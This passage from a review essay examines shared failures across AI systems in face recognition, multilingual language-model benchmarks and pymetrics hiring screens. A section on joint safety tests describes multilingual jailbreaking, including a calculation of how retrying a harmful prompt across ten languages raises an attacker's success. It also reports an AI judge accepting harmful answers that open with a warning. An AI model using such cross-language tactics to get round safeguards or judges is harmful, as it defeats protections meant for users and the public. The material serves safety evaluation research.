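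False positives can lead to wrongful arrests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine in the United States by March 2026 that involved a face recognition error, and most of the people arrested were Black. It attributes them partly to how people used the systems, for example by searching with a grainy photograph.

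Some algorithms avoid gaps of this size. In the 2019 tests, Grother and colleagues detected no difference in false positive rates between groups for some database-search algorithms, including one from Idemia. According to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*, Idemia announced in 2022 that its latest algorithm for comparing two photographs also had nearly identical rates across groups. For the related task of age estimation, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that disparities were falling among the newest algorithms.

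Like the earlier audits, NIST published rates for each algorithm separately, so these do not show how often two algorithms fail on the same pair of photographs.

### Tracking the same cases across vendors

Toups and colleagues counted joint failures directly. They used an existing record of the answers that nine commercial systems gave to eleven datasets each year from 2020 to 2022. There were three systems for each of three tasks:

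- recognising the emotion in a face (Google, Microsoft and Face++);
- recognising a spoken command or digit (Google, Microsoft and IBM);
- judging whether a review is positive or negative (Google, Amazon and Baidu).

On FER+, a dataset of about 6,400 faces, the three systems had error rates of 15.6%, 31.6% and 32.3%. If they failed independently, all three would be wrong on 0.156 × 0.316 × 0.323 = 1.6% of the images, or about 100. In fact, all three were wrong on 6.6%, or about 420.

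The other two systems were both wrong on 42% of the images that the best system missed, compared with the 10% expected if failures were independent. A customer who used them as backups could therefore correct at most 58% of the best system's errors, instead of 90%, and only if the customer knew which system to believe.

The table shows the same calculation for six of the datasets.

| Dataset | Best system's error rate | All three fail: baseline | All three fail: observed | Best system's errors that both others share |
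|---|---|---|---|---|
| FER+ (faces) | 15.6% | 1.6% | 6.6% | 42% |
| EXPW (faces) | 27.2% | 3.6% | 18.1% | 67% |
| DIGIT (spoken digits) | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 59% |
| FLUENT (spoken commands) | 1.9% | 0.004% | 1.0% | 53% |
| WAIMAI (Chinese takeaway reviews) | 11.0% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 59% |
| YELP (reviews) | 4.3% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 49% |

The observed rate exceeded the baseline in all eleven datasets. For FLUENT it was about 260 times the baseline, although the excess was only one percentage point. The share of the best system's errors that both other systems also made varied less, ranging from about a third to two thirds in ten datasets and falling to about an eighth in the other.

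Each row of these failure matrices represents one image, recording or review, so a systemic failure means that all three systems failed on the same item. It does not necessarily mean that no product works for the person concerned. For example, every recogniser may get a speaker's "seven" wrong but the same speaker's "eight" right. An audit would need many recordings from each speaker to find people for whom no product works.

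### Updates that miss the worst-served cases

Toups and colleagues found that when products improved, they mostly corrected errors that at least one rival did not make. They looked at every system whose accuracy on a dataset rose by at least half a percentage point in a year. On average, both rivals also got wrong 27% of the cases that such a system could have corrected, but only about 10% of the cases it did correct. An error was therefore roughly three times as likely to be corrected if at least one rival got the case right as it was if both got it wrong.

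Amazon's error rate on the WAIMAI reviews fell by 2.5 points between 2020 and 2021, and its system got 303 more reviews right overall. But the number of reviews that Amazon, Baidu and Google all got wrong did not change, because Amazon's system corrected its errors on 78 of them and made new errors on 78 others that Baidu and Google were already getting wrong.

This can happen even if vendors neglect no one. A case that three systems get wrong is probably harder than one that only a single system gets wrong, so an ordinary update is less likely to fix it. Toups and colleagues also found that when a system got worse, its new errors fell disproportionately on cases that competing systems already got wrong. Whatever the reason, a falling average error rate is weak evidence that there are fewer cases that every system gets wrong.

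### Skin lesions, models and dermatologists

Toups and colleagues broke down a medical dataset by group, but not the eleven commercial datasets. The medical dataset had 656 photographs of skin lesions, and a biopsy had established whether each lesion was malignant. The researchers compared two AI models, ModelDerm and DeepDerm, with two dermatologists who judged the same photographs.

The two models failed together more often than they would if their errors were independent, and the excess depended on skin tone. The joint failure rate was 8.2 percentage points above the baseline for the darkest skin tones and 1.5 points below it for the lightest. A patient with dark skin would therefore benefit less from a second model than the models' error rates suggest.

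The dataset is small, so the figures are uncertain. If its three skin-tone categories were equal in size, 8.2 points would correspond to about 18 photographs and 1.5 points to about three. The 1.5-point figure could easily be due to chance. Models can also share errors because they are biased towards the same answer. Toups and colleagues left out a third model that classified almost every lesion as benign and so missed nearly all the cancers. A milder bias towards "benign" in the other two could produce some of their joint failures.

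The two dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than the models' did. Both were wrong on 155 photographs (24%), both were right on 356, and exactly one was wrong on the remaining 145. Their average error rate was about 35%, so if they had erred independently, both would have been wrong on at most 12%. On average, when a given dermatologist was wrong, the other was also wrong about two thirds of the time.

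Unlike the models, the dermatologists showed no significant difference in overlap between skin tones. Replacing the two models with the two dermatologists would have made the overlap more equal across skin tones, but would not have made a second opinion more independent. Two dermatologists are too few to represent the profession, but the result is a reason not to assume that human decision-makers fail independently.

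### Whether difficult cases explain the overlap

Toups and colleagues tested in three ways whether the systems fail together because some cases are hard for everyone. They first used the FER+ faces, each labelled by ten people. All three systems failed more often on faces whose emotion the labellers disagreed about, so ambiguity explains some of the overlap. But joint failures exceeded the baseline at every level of disagreement, including among the clearest images. Toups and colleagues also looked at a random sample of the faces that all three systems got wrong and had no difficulty labelling them.

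Whether ambiguity strengthens the effect depends on the measure. The excess of observed over expected joint failures, in percentage points, was largest for the most ambiguous faces, but the ratio of observed to expected joint failures was largest for the clearest faces, where the baseline was lowest.

In the second test, Toups and colleagues divided the skin photographs by whether the dermatologists had got them right. Where both dermatologists were right, the two models failed together about as often as independence predicts. Where both were wrong, the models' results overlapped strongly. Here, difficulty for humans seems to account for much of the overlap. But the models were also both right more often than expected on the photographs that both dermatologists got wrong. Toups and colleagues speculate that these images contain few useful clues, so the models rely on the same few features.

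The third test was a calculation. They assumed that a share α of the cases is hard and that the systems fail independently within the hard and easy groups. A system with an overall error rate f then has an error rate of

(1 + Δ)f on hard cases and [1 − αΔ/(1 − α)]f on easy ones,

where Δ measures how much harder the hard cases are than average. The second expression keeps the overall error rate at f. Across the datasets, the best fit usually had 20% to 30% of cases in the hard group, with error rates two to five times the average.

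For FER+, a hard group of 20% of the images and a Δ of about 1.7 would reproduce the observed systemic failure rate of 6.6%. The three systems would have error rates of 42%, 86% and 88% on the hard images, and 9%, 18% and 18% on the rest. Toups and colleagues consider the differences their model requires quite extreme. They are less surprising because item response models fitted to language-model leaderboards also show large differences in difficulty between questions.

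These tests cannot show that any case is inherently difficult. Toups and colleagues argue that difficulty depends on the observer, since images that fool a model can be easy for a person. They expect shared components, such as training data or pretrained models, to explain part of the overlap in failures, but they could not test this because the vendors disclose so little about their systems.

Toups and colleagues also argue that the harm is the same whatever the explanation, because someone whom every system fails is equally excluded whether the case was hard or the systems were alike. That is right about the person's immediate situation, but the cause matters for deciding what to do next. At present, a vendor may not know that its rivals fail the same people, so Toups and colleagues suggest that policymakers monitor failures across vendors and give the people affected a way to seek redress.

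## Tests of language models across languages and countries

A Khmer speaker who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot can try another company's model or ask the same model again in English. Switching models doesn't help if they all fail on the same Khmer questions, and switching languages doesn't help if the model is wrong in every language. Researchers need a failure matrix with a column for each model to measure the first problem, and a matrix of one model's failures with a column for each language to measure the second.

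Most multilingual benchmarks report only average scores, which can set limits on the overlap but not measure it.

### Languages in which many models do badly

In *DEEPSEA*, Han, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested models in 12 South-East Asian languages. They class Vietnamese, Filipino, Indonesian and Thai as high-resource, meaning that plenty of digital text exists in them. The other eight are low-resource: Burmese, Cebuano, Ilocano, Javanese, Khmer, Lao, Malay and Sundanese. The table gives accuracy on school mathematics and, for reading questions, a score out of 100 for how closely the wording of the models' answers matched the correct answers.

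| Model | Maths: English | Maths: low-resource | Reading: English | Reading: low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2 | 96.4 | 87.9 | 81.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8 | 95.4 | 87.1 | 80.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.4 | 92.8 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| SEA-LION v4 27B | 96.0 | 83.8 | 85.6 | 74.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.0 | 83.6 | 85.5 | 73.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.6 | 38.8 | 71.1 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.2 | 36.2 | 71.9 | 37.9 |

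The three commercial models lose less than four points in mathematics, while the two smallest models lose about 50. Llama and Qwen fail on 61% and 64% of the mathematics questions in low-resource languages, so they must fail together on at least 25%. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on 39%. In English, they fail together on at most 7%. SEA-LION, a model adapted for South-East Asian languages, scores almost the same as Gemma, so switching between them would not raise a user's average accuracy.

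Han and colleagues used a reading test that required models to copy each answer word for word from a passage, and they measured how often a model's answer appeared in the passage at all. For Burmese and Khmer, this rate fell sharply in four of the five models they compared, all except Gemini 3 Pro. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because both languages have their own digits and models often wrote Western digits where the passage used native ones. A correct number would then count as missing from the passage.

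Other benchmarks show similar weaknesses. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared six model families on a test on which random guessing would score 50%. The best models scored almost 99% in the languages with the most text, but every family scored between 60% and 69% in those with the least.

Sometimes one model still works where the others fail. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) measured how well models preserve a text when translating it through a sequence of languages. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 90 on sequences of better-resourced languages and 75.4 on low-resource African and South American ones, where the next best model scored only 43.7. Speakers of those low-resource languages could therefore gain a lot by choosing Gemini, but they would have no comparable model to fall back on.

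These gaps are shrinking. In *M-GATE* (2026), the earliest models averaged about 0.33 on translation for low-resource languages, and the best recent ones reach about 0.74. Average scores for high-resource languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85. The low-resource figures exaggerate the improvement somewhat, because they compare the best recent models with an average of early ones.

### Facts about different countries

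A model can also be fluent in a user's language but often be wrong about the user's country. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of language and country separately, using 100 questions about national population and health statistics, such as the fertility rate. They put each question to eight models for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba.

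In English, the models averaged about 50% on the British and American questions but 20% on the Nigerian ones. The three strongest models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, scored between 66% and 79% on the British and American questions and 28% or 29% on the Nigerian ones. If their failures were independent, all three would fail on about 37% of the Nigerian questions and on no more than 4% of the British or American ones. The actual share of Nigerian questions that all three fail could be anywhere from 15% to 71%.

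Models from the United States, Europe and China all did badly on the Nigerian questions, so buying from a developer in another part of the world would not have solved the problem. The American models did not consistently do better on American questions than on British ones. In face recognition, by contrast, some Chinese algorithms did well on the East Asian faces that most others confused.

The Nigerian result may depend heavily on one missing source, since 81 of the 100 answers come from a single survey report. But it is not limited to Nigeria. When Afolabi and colleagues asked their best-performing frontier model about all 54 African countries in English, it scored 96% on culture, 98% on politics and 26% on statistics. Local statistics can be hard for models in rich countries too. Afolabi and colleagues cite LocalBench, a benchmark on American counties, with a score of 57% on narrative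 questions and less than 16% on numerical ones.

Broader tests of factual knowledge mostly find the same regional order. In *ListQA* (2026), where models must list facts drawn from Wikipedia, every model family did worst on African and Asian content. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) reports that every model tested checked statements from the Global North more accurately than those from the Global South.

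In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), one exception was the model Velvet-14B, which answered 66% of questions about Africa correctly and 59% of those about Europe, a difference too large to be chance. The questions about each continent were different, so the African ones may have been easier. Afolabi and colleagues avoid this problem by asking the same question about each country.

### Why models struggle with the same languages

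The simplest explanation is a shortage of training text. Developers draw on much of the same public web, so a language with little text there is scarce in all their datasets. In the Nigerian study, average accuracy fell from English to Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, roughly in line with how much web text each language has. Adapting models to Nigerian languages did not overcome the shortage. N-ATLaS, a small model trained on about 200,000 Igbo instruction examples, answered only 6% of the Nigerian questions correctly in Igbo.

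Nigerian Pidgin is an exception. It has only about 1,600 Wikipedia articles, the fewest of the five languages, but asking in Pidgin instead of English lowered scores by less than three points on average. Pidgin takes much of its vocabulary from English, so models can use what they learned from English text.

A model can also confuse a language with a similar one that is better represented in its training data. In Ilocano, a language of the Philippines, "lawas" means "week", but in Cebuano it means "body". Han and colleagues found that models working on Ilocano mathematics problems sometimes began to reason about health. Two models that learned more Cebuano than Ilocano could easily make this mistake on the same question. Han and colleagues say such confusion was not the main cause of errors, but they suspect it also affects pairs such as Thai and Lao.

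A third possible cause is tokenization, which divides text into the short pieces, or tokens, that a model processes. Tokenizers often break unfamiliar scripts into many small pieces. GPT-5's tokenizer uses almost seven times as many tokens for Lao as for the same text in English, while Gemini 3 Pro's uses 2.3 times as many. This makes Lao slower and more expensive to process, and a model can process less of it at once.

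But it is less clear that tokenization causes the errors. Gemma 3's tokenizer also handles these scripts relatively efficiently, yet Gemma 3 27B still lost 12 points in low-resource mathematics. It scored only 69% in Ilocano, which uses the Latin alphabet. *Language Unalignability* (Hsieh and Lian, 2026) describes a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash in 204 languages. Language family and the amount of available text each predicted translation quality, but script was not a significant predictor. The test cannot rule out an effect of script, because it used only ten sentences per language and languages with unusual scripts often have little available text.

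### Models that collapse together but give different answers

Hsieh and Lian also describe an experiment with a known shared cause. Yami is an endangered language of Orchid Island in Taiwan, home to about 5,000 Tao people. Researchers fine-tuned nine models to translate between Yami and Filipino, a related language. In one part of each network, they let training change at most 1% of the neurons, chosen for their association with Filipino. They then asked the models to translate 3,566 Yami items into Chinese.

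All nine models scored zero on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. Eight of the models had a favourite wrong phrase that they repeated for many unrelated inputs:

| Model | Most frequent output, in English | Times repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | small fish | 125 |
| Qwen3-14B | hair | 137 |
| Qwen3-32B | small boat | 270 |
| Gemma 3 4B | very difficult | 57 |
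| Gemma 3 12B | hunting | 34 |
| Gemma 3 27B | catch by hand | 45 |
| SeaLLMs v3 7B | small boat | 86 |
| SEA-LION v4 27B | conch shell | 64 |

The ninth model, NLLB-200, returned a blank for 406 items. The models therefore failed together without giving the same wrong answer.

Each model's most common phrases account for only 1% to 8% of its output, so the table does not show how often two models produced the same sentence. The researchers caused the collapse themselves, so it is weak evidence of how often such failures occur in ordinary use. The collapse probably did not depend on which neurons they chose, because eight of the nine models also scored zero when they selected the neurons at random.

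### Whether an error recurs in every language

Asking a model again in another language helps only if it fails on different questions in that language. Average scores alone are seldom enough to tell whether it does, just as with pairs of systems.

The Nigerian scores set limits on how many questions each model failed in all five languages. Mistral Large 3, for example, gave 17, 14, 7, 2 and 2 correct answers out of 100. Even if these 42 answers were all to different questions, it failed the other 58 in every language. It failed at most 83 in every language, because it got 17 right in English. The last column below gives these limits for six of the models.

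| Model | English | Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yoruba | Wrong in all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 28 | 26 | 29 | 31 | 22 | 0–69 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 26 | 21 | 25 | 24 | 0–72 |
| Grok 4.6 | 29 | 23 | 25 | 25 | 19 | 0–71 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15 | 17 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 41–83 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 45–82 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 17 | 14 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 58–83 |

For the three strongest models, the averages alone do not prove that any error recurred in every language. Afolabi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that most of the facts are missing in all five. When they kept the questions in the Nigerian languages but asked for answers in English, average accuracy changed by less than two points. This suggests that the models did not struggle to express the answers, though they might have misunderstood the questions.

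On the British and American questions, average accuracy fell from about 50% in English to about 27% in Yoruba, so a Yoruba speaker who can ask in English would get many more right answers. For Nigerian statistics, average accuracy was only nine points higher in English than in Yoruba. Switching to English helps most with facts that the model has already learned in English.

Whether language or missing knowledge is the bigger obstacle for models also depends on the subject. Afolabi and colleagues cite Afri-MCQA, a benchmark of everyday African culture, on which models had more trouble understanding the language than with missing knowledge. They also cite earlier work in which larger models were more accurate in each language but no more consistent between languages.

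Models can often answer questions in other languages better if they reason in English. Han and colleagues found that reasoning in English was at least as accurate as reasoning in the language of the question, with the clearest gains in science and in low-resource languages. A model can therefore correctly answer a question in Lao that it would otherwise get wrong, without any new knowledge, but its answer then also depends on its English.

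#### Questions that need documents in two languages

Some questions require a model to combine facts from documents in different languages. One example in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (Meng, Mohammed and Monz, 2026) is the question of which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in a film. An English document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and a French one gives her position as chief of protocol.

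Meng and colleagues tested language models in English, French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese on questions that required two documents, one containing the final answer and one linking the question to it. The language of the answer document mattered most. Putting it in a different language lowered the score by an average of 8.5 points out of 100 across the models, compared with 0.8 points for the linking document. The drop for the answer document ranged from 2.8 points for Gemma 3 27B to 13.4 for Aya Expanse 8B.

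Mixing languages did not always lower scores. Gemma's score on Chinese questions rose from 32 to 40 when both documents were in languages other than Chinese. The documents were machine-translated, so some of the differences may come from translation quality.

Gemma also sometimes answered a two-step question correctly but could not answer one of the steps on its own. When it answered a Chinese question correctly using documents in mixed languages, it failed a separate question about the first step 33% of the time, compared with 16% when everything was in Chinese. The opposite problem, in which a model gets both steps right but the whole question wrong, was not generally more common with mixed languages. It accounted for 5% to 11% of Gemma's wrong answers with mixed languages and 3% to 18% with a single language.

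Answers can also vary between languages without being wrong, so counting every difference as a failure would overstate how often models fail. In *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, Baluta (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same 12 prompts in six European languages and found that its French answers were about 30% longer than its German ones.

### Joint safety tests

National AI safety institutes and other public bodies jointly tested whether the safeguards of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 hold in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The results are reported anonymously, as Model A and Model B. Human reviewers judged an average of 85.1% of Model A's responses and 73.7% of Model B's acceptable. The safeguards tended to perform slightly worse in other languages than in English, but the gap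 stayed within about 10 to 15 percentage points.

Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking, meaning attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable responses to only about half of these prompts. The two models did not always share a weakness, and in Kiswahili their results differed by up to 31 points within a category. On privacy, Model A scored about 8 points lower in English than in the best other language, and Model B about 14 points lower.

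The models were about as likely to fail in Cantonese on prompts they had succeeded on in English as to succeed in Cantonese on prompts they had failed in English. When a model fails on different prompts in different languages, honest users benefit because they can ask again in another language, but attackers can do this too. Suppose that a safeguard fails on 15% of harmful prompts in each of ten languages. An attacker who tries all ten will succeed with 15% of prompts if the safeguard fails on the same ones in every language, but with about 80% if its failures are independent.

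An automated check may not catch these failures. Vij and colleagues found that a third model, used as a judge, disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Jailbreaking prompts caused the most disagreements in every non-English language where they were tested, so the judge was least reliable on the kind of prompt for which the safeguards were weakest. It often accepted responses that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information.

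These results come from two fairly small models, mostly with a single run per language. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) reports a similar result from a separate exercise in Singapore, where testers broke through safeguards more often in Asia-Pacific regional languages than in English.

### Faulty questions and faulty scoring

If most strong models fail on a translated question, the question itself may be wrong. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) examined MGSM, a widely used set of 250 school mathematics problems translated into ten languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English but 80.0% in French, and other models also did poorly in French. A failure matrix of these results would probably have shown a large shared weakness in French.

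Most of the gap between GPT-5's English and French scores came from errors in the test. French uses a dot or a space to separate thousands, so a scoring program written for English formatting misread answers such as "2.000". Fixing this raised GPT-5's French score by about 10 points, and correcting faulty questions added another 8.4. The gap shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2, and GPT-5's recorded French failures fell from 50 to 4. Gemma 3 27B's score in Bengali rose from 45% to 91%, mainly because the corrected program could read Bengali digits and the original could not.

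Some translations had changed the problem. In one German translation, "every second glass costs only 60% of the price" became "each additional glass." If the first glass costs $5, ten glasses cost $40 in the English version and $32 in the German one. A model that understands the German correctly will answer $32 and be marked wrong, because the answer key is $40.

To find such errors, Peter and colleagues flagged each translated question that most strong models failed. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate it again, checked that the new version preserved the relevant facts, and retested the models. If the models still failed, the researchers repeated the process or, if the original was ambiguous, reworded the question. They also changed 22 of the English questions.

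This method can miss translation errors when models infer the intended meaning, as most did when one translation replaced "Tuesday" with "Thursday". It can also hide real weaknesses in the models, because it keeps changing a question until they succeed. Evaluators could check for this by retranslating a random sample of unflagged questions and measuring how much the scores on them change.

Three checks help to separate a bad test item from a weakness that models share:

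| Check | Sign of a bad item | Sign of a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Read the models' full answers | The right answer in a format the program misread | A wrong answer in any format |
| Have a fluent speaker answer without seeing the key | The speaker disagrees with the key | The speaker agrees with the key |
| Have a person retranslate the question | The models now succeed | The models still fail |

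Agreement between the models alone does not show whether a question is faulty or the models have made the same mistake. They might all answer $32 because the German question is faulty, but they might also all misread "lawas" as "body".

After the corrections, GPT-OSS 20B still scored 81.2% in Swahili, compared with 99.6% in English. This gap is probably real rather than the result of errors in the test, because GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all scored above 98% on the same Swahili questions.

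*Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (Xu and Abdullah, 2026) tested whether five models could tell which of two simulated patients was more depressed. Every model was most accurate in English. Llama 3 8B fell from 84% in English to 45% in Bengali, no better than guessing. GPT-4o-mini still reached 92% in Bengali, so the Bengali dialogues must have contained enough information to judge severity. In Mandarin, every model scored between 76% and 86%, so those dialogues may have been less clear.

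### Why average scores are not enough

*EYE-Q* (Najar, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on picture puzzles and found a correlation of 0.98 between their accuracy on Persian puzzles and on puzzles that combine Persian and English. As with the tests on scientific problems, a high correlation between average scores does not show joint failure. It also cannot show whether an error recurs across languages, because the two sets contain different puzzles.

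Most of these multilingual studies report averages or rates instead of each model's result on each item. Han et al., Peter et al., Meng et al. and Najar et al. have released their test questions, so other researchers could run several models on them and build the missing failure matrices. Hsieh and Lian withhold the Yami translations because others own the underlying texts. The public Helm matrix has results for each item, but no language or country labels.

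## Hiring records from one vendor and the dispute over harm

Studies of hiring usually count rejections instead of errors because there is no record of the correct decision for each applicant. In their 2022 work on shared components, Bommasani and colleagues defined failure broadly enough to cover both. Some of the same researchers later obtained screening records from pymetrics, a company that built hiring algorithms for large employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. The data agreement did not allow pymetrics to veto the findings. Each applicant has an ID number, so the records form a failure matrix with positions as columns and gaps wherever a person did not apply.

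Applicants to these positions played 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model scored every applicant from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored at least 0.5, on average 58% of a position's applicants. It reused a person's game results for 330 days, so if someone applied for five jobs in a year, pymetrics usually judged all five applications on the same results.

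Bommasani, Bana and colleagues found 42 models that each screened applicants for more than one company. A person who applied to two companies using the same model would have got the same score from both. Very few people did this, so nearly all the overlap in the data comes from different models built by one vendor.

### The four-fifths rule

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses the four-fifths rule to detect hiring methods that may disadvantage a group. The rule compares the group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who pass, with the rate of the group that passes most often. A ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant. For selection rates s₁ (the higher) and s₂, and n₁ and n₂ applicants, the test is whether

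z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

is at least 1.96, where p̂ is the selection rate of the two groups combined. Adverse impact can prompt an investigation, but it does not by itself make a hiring method illegal.

Across all positions combined, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio is 52.5 / 58.3, or 0.90, which passes the test comfortably. Researchers at pymetrics had published a similar result.

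Pooling can hide a large gap at a few positions. Suppose ten positions each have 100 Black and 100 white applicants. Nine models recommend 60% of both groups, while the tenth recommends 60% of the white applicants and 40% of the Black ones. At the tenth position the ratio is 0.67 and z is 2.8, so it shows adverse impact. Pooled over all ten positions, the selection rates are 60% for white applicants and 58% for Black applicants, and the ratio is 0.97.

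Bommasani, Bana and colleagues tested each position separately and, after correcting for the number of tests, found adverse impact against Black applicants at 82 of 772 positions (10.6%) and against Asian applicants at 47 of 883 (5.3%). The 82 positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, and the 47 received 14.7% of those from Asian applicants. These shares are higher than the shares of positions partly because a gap is easier to detect at a position with many applicants. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most favoured group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed.

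Chance is unlikely to explain the adverse impact against Black applicants. The data contain almost as many Hispanic applicants as Black ones, yet only six of 748 positions showed adverse impact against Hispanic applicants. The games included no questions about race, and pymetrics tried to remove racial gaps from each model before using it.

The choice between pooled and separate analysis also matters for regulation. New York City requires employers that use hiring algorithms to commission a bias audit, and the city's worked example appears to merge data from different positions and employers. An audit that pools data this way could miss the gaps that Bommasani, Bana and colleagues found.

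### People whom every model rejected

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. Only 522 people made exactly ten applications, so the 4% is about 21 people.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues calculated the independence baseline from the rejection rates of the positions each person had applied to. The observed rate of complete rejection exceeded the baseline for every number of applications. If every model independently rejected half of its applicants, about 6% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all of them, as would about 0.1% of those who applied to ten. Each further application would halve the risk of complete rejection. In the data, each application beyond the fourth reduced it by only about 14%.

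Some of this excess may arise because people usually stop applying once they find a job, so those who reach a tenth application probably include many whom the models had already rejected several times. A simulation by Bommasani, Bana and colleagues avoids this problem. They chose 1,000 applicants at random and had pymetrics score them with every model that still ran, which produced complete results for 939 people and 495 models. Every person got recommendations from at least 52 models, or about 11% of the total.

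Because nobody applies for 495 jobs, the researchers also simulated a narrower search. For each person, they listed the models that had assessed that person and every model that shared an applicant with one of those, which came to 145 models on average. They then drew models from the list at random and counted how often all of them rejected the person. The average rate fell below 0.1% only at 25 applications, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The risk would be much higher for the least successful applicant. If ten models were drawn from all 495, all ten would reject that person about a third of the time. With 25 models, this would happen about 6% of the time.

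For comparison, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent 83,000 applications with invented résumés to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the rate of complete rejection matched the baseline expected if companies' decisions were independent (p = 0.69). With four applications, for example, the expected rate was 33% and the observed rate was 29%. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore be particular to screening by a single vendor.

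This comparison has two weaknesses. The companies used an unknown mix of human and algorithmic screening, so the comparison does not isolate human judgement. More importantly, the economists designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ. Eckhardt and Lee's formula shows that such differences produce joint failures even when the decision-makers have nothing in common. Suppose a quarter of applicants face an 80% chance of rejection at any position, the rest face a 40% chance, and employers otherwise decide independently. The overall rejection rate is 50%, but 12% of people who apply to four positions would be rejected from all of them, as would 2.7% of those who apply to ten. These figures are close to the 10% and 4% in the pymetrics data.

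The records include no independent measure of merit, so they cannot show whether the people with poor prospects were unsuited to the jobs or merely bad at the games. It is therefore unknown which rejections were errors. The excess is solid evidence that one vendor's models tend to reject the same people, but not that those rejections were mistaken or that different vendors' models would have given different results.

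About 60% of applicants did not state their race. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues think this led them to undercount adverse impact, because they had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported it. The selection rates could also be too high or too low if applicants who state their race differ from those who do not. The records cover only jobs that used pymetrics, so an applicant rejected by every model may have found work elsewhere.

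The study also treats a recommendation as a decision. Some employers saw applicants in three or five tiers instead of two, and the researchers do not know whom any employer hired. They reason that recruiters could hardly read every application when positions drew an average of 2,404. That is plausible for the positions with the most applicants, but earlier research on smaller applicant pools found that recruiters shortlisted between 18% and 31% of candidates from the bottom half of a ranking.

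### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

How often shared rejection happens doesn't show whether it does extra harm. Kleinberg and Raghavan studied the harm to employers using a model in which two firms each want to hire one person. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the candidate it ranks highest among those still available. A firm can use its own human evaluator, whose ranking is independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

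An example with three candidates, worth $20,000, $10,000 and nothing to either firm, shows what can go wrong. Rankings follow the Mallows model, one of those that Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse, which divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor for each pair of candidates in the wrong order. If this factor is 2 for the human evaluators and 2.15 for the algorithm, the humans get the whole order right 38% of the time and the algorithm 41%. The table gives a firm's expected gain in thousands of dollars.

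| | Other firm uses a human | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses a human | 12.41 | 12.30 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 12.72 | 12.33 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each expects to gain 12.33, compared with 12.41 if each used a human instead. The chance that both miss the best candidate rises from 11.6% to 12.9%. Neither firm will hire a candidate whom the shared algorithm wrongly ranks last, while a second human might correct the first one's mistake.

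Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that in the Mallows model there is always some level of accuracy at which this happens. The effect is usually small. In one of their examples, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected gain falls from 0.552 to 0.551. In another, the loss is about 4%. Such percentages depend on where the scale starts. The loss in the table is 0.7%, but it would be 3.5% if the firms measured each candidate's value relative to the average candidate. Under a different standard model of ranking, sharing makes no difference. An accurate enough algorithm also beats two humans, even when both firms use it.

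*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) shows that in a more general hiring market, where firms choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the total value of their hires is at least half of the best achievable. The paper concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. The support for this conclusion comes mainly from the small losses in particular examples, since the general result still allows a loss of up to half the achievable value.

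### Whether exclusion is a harm of its own

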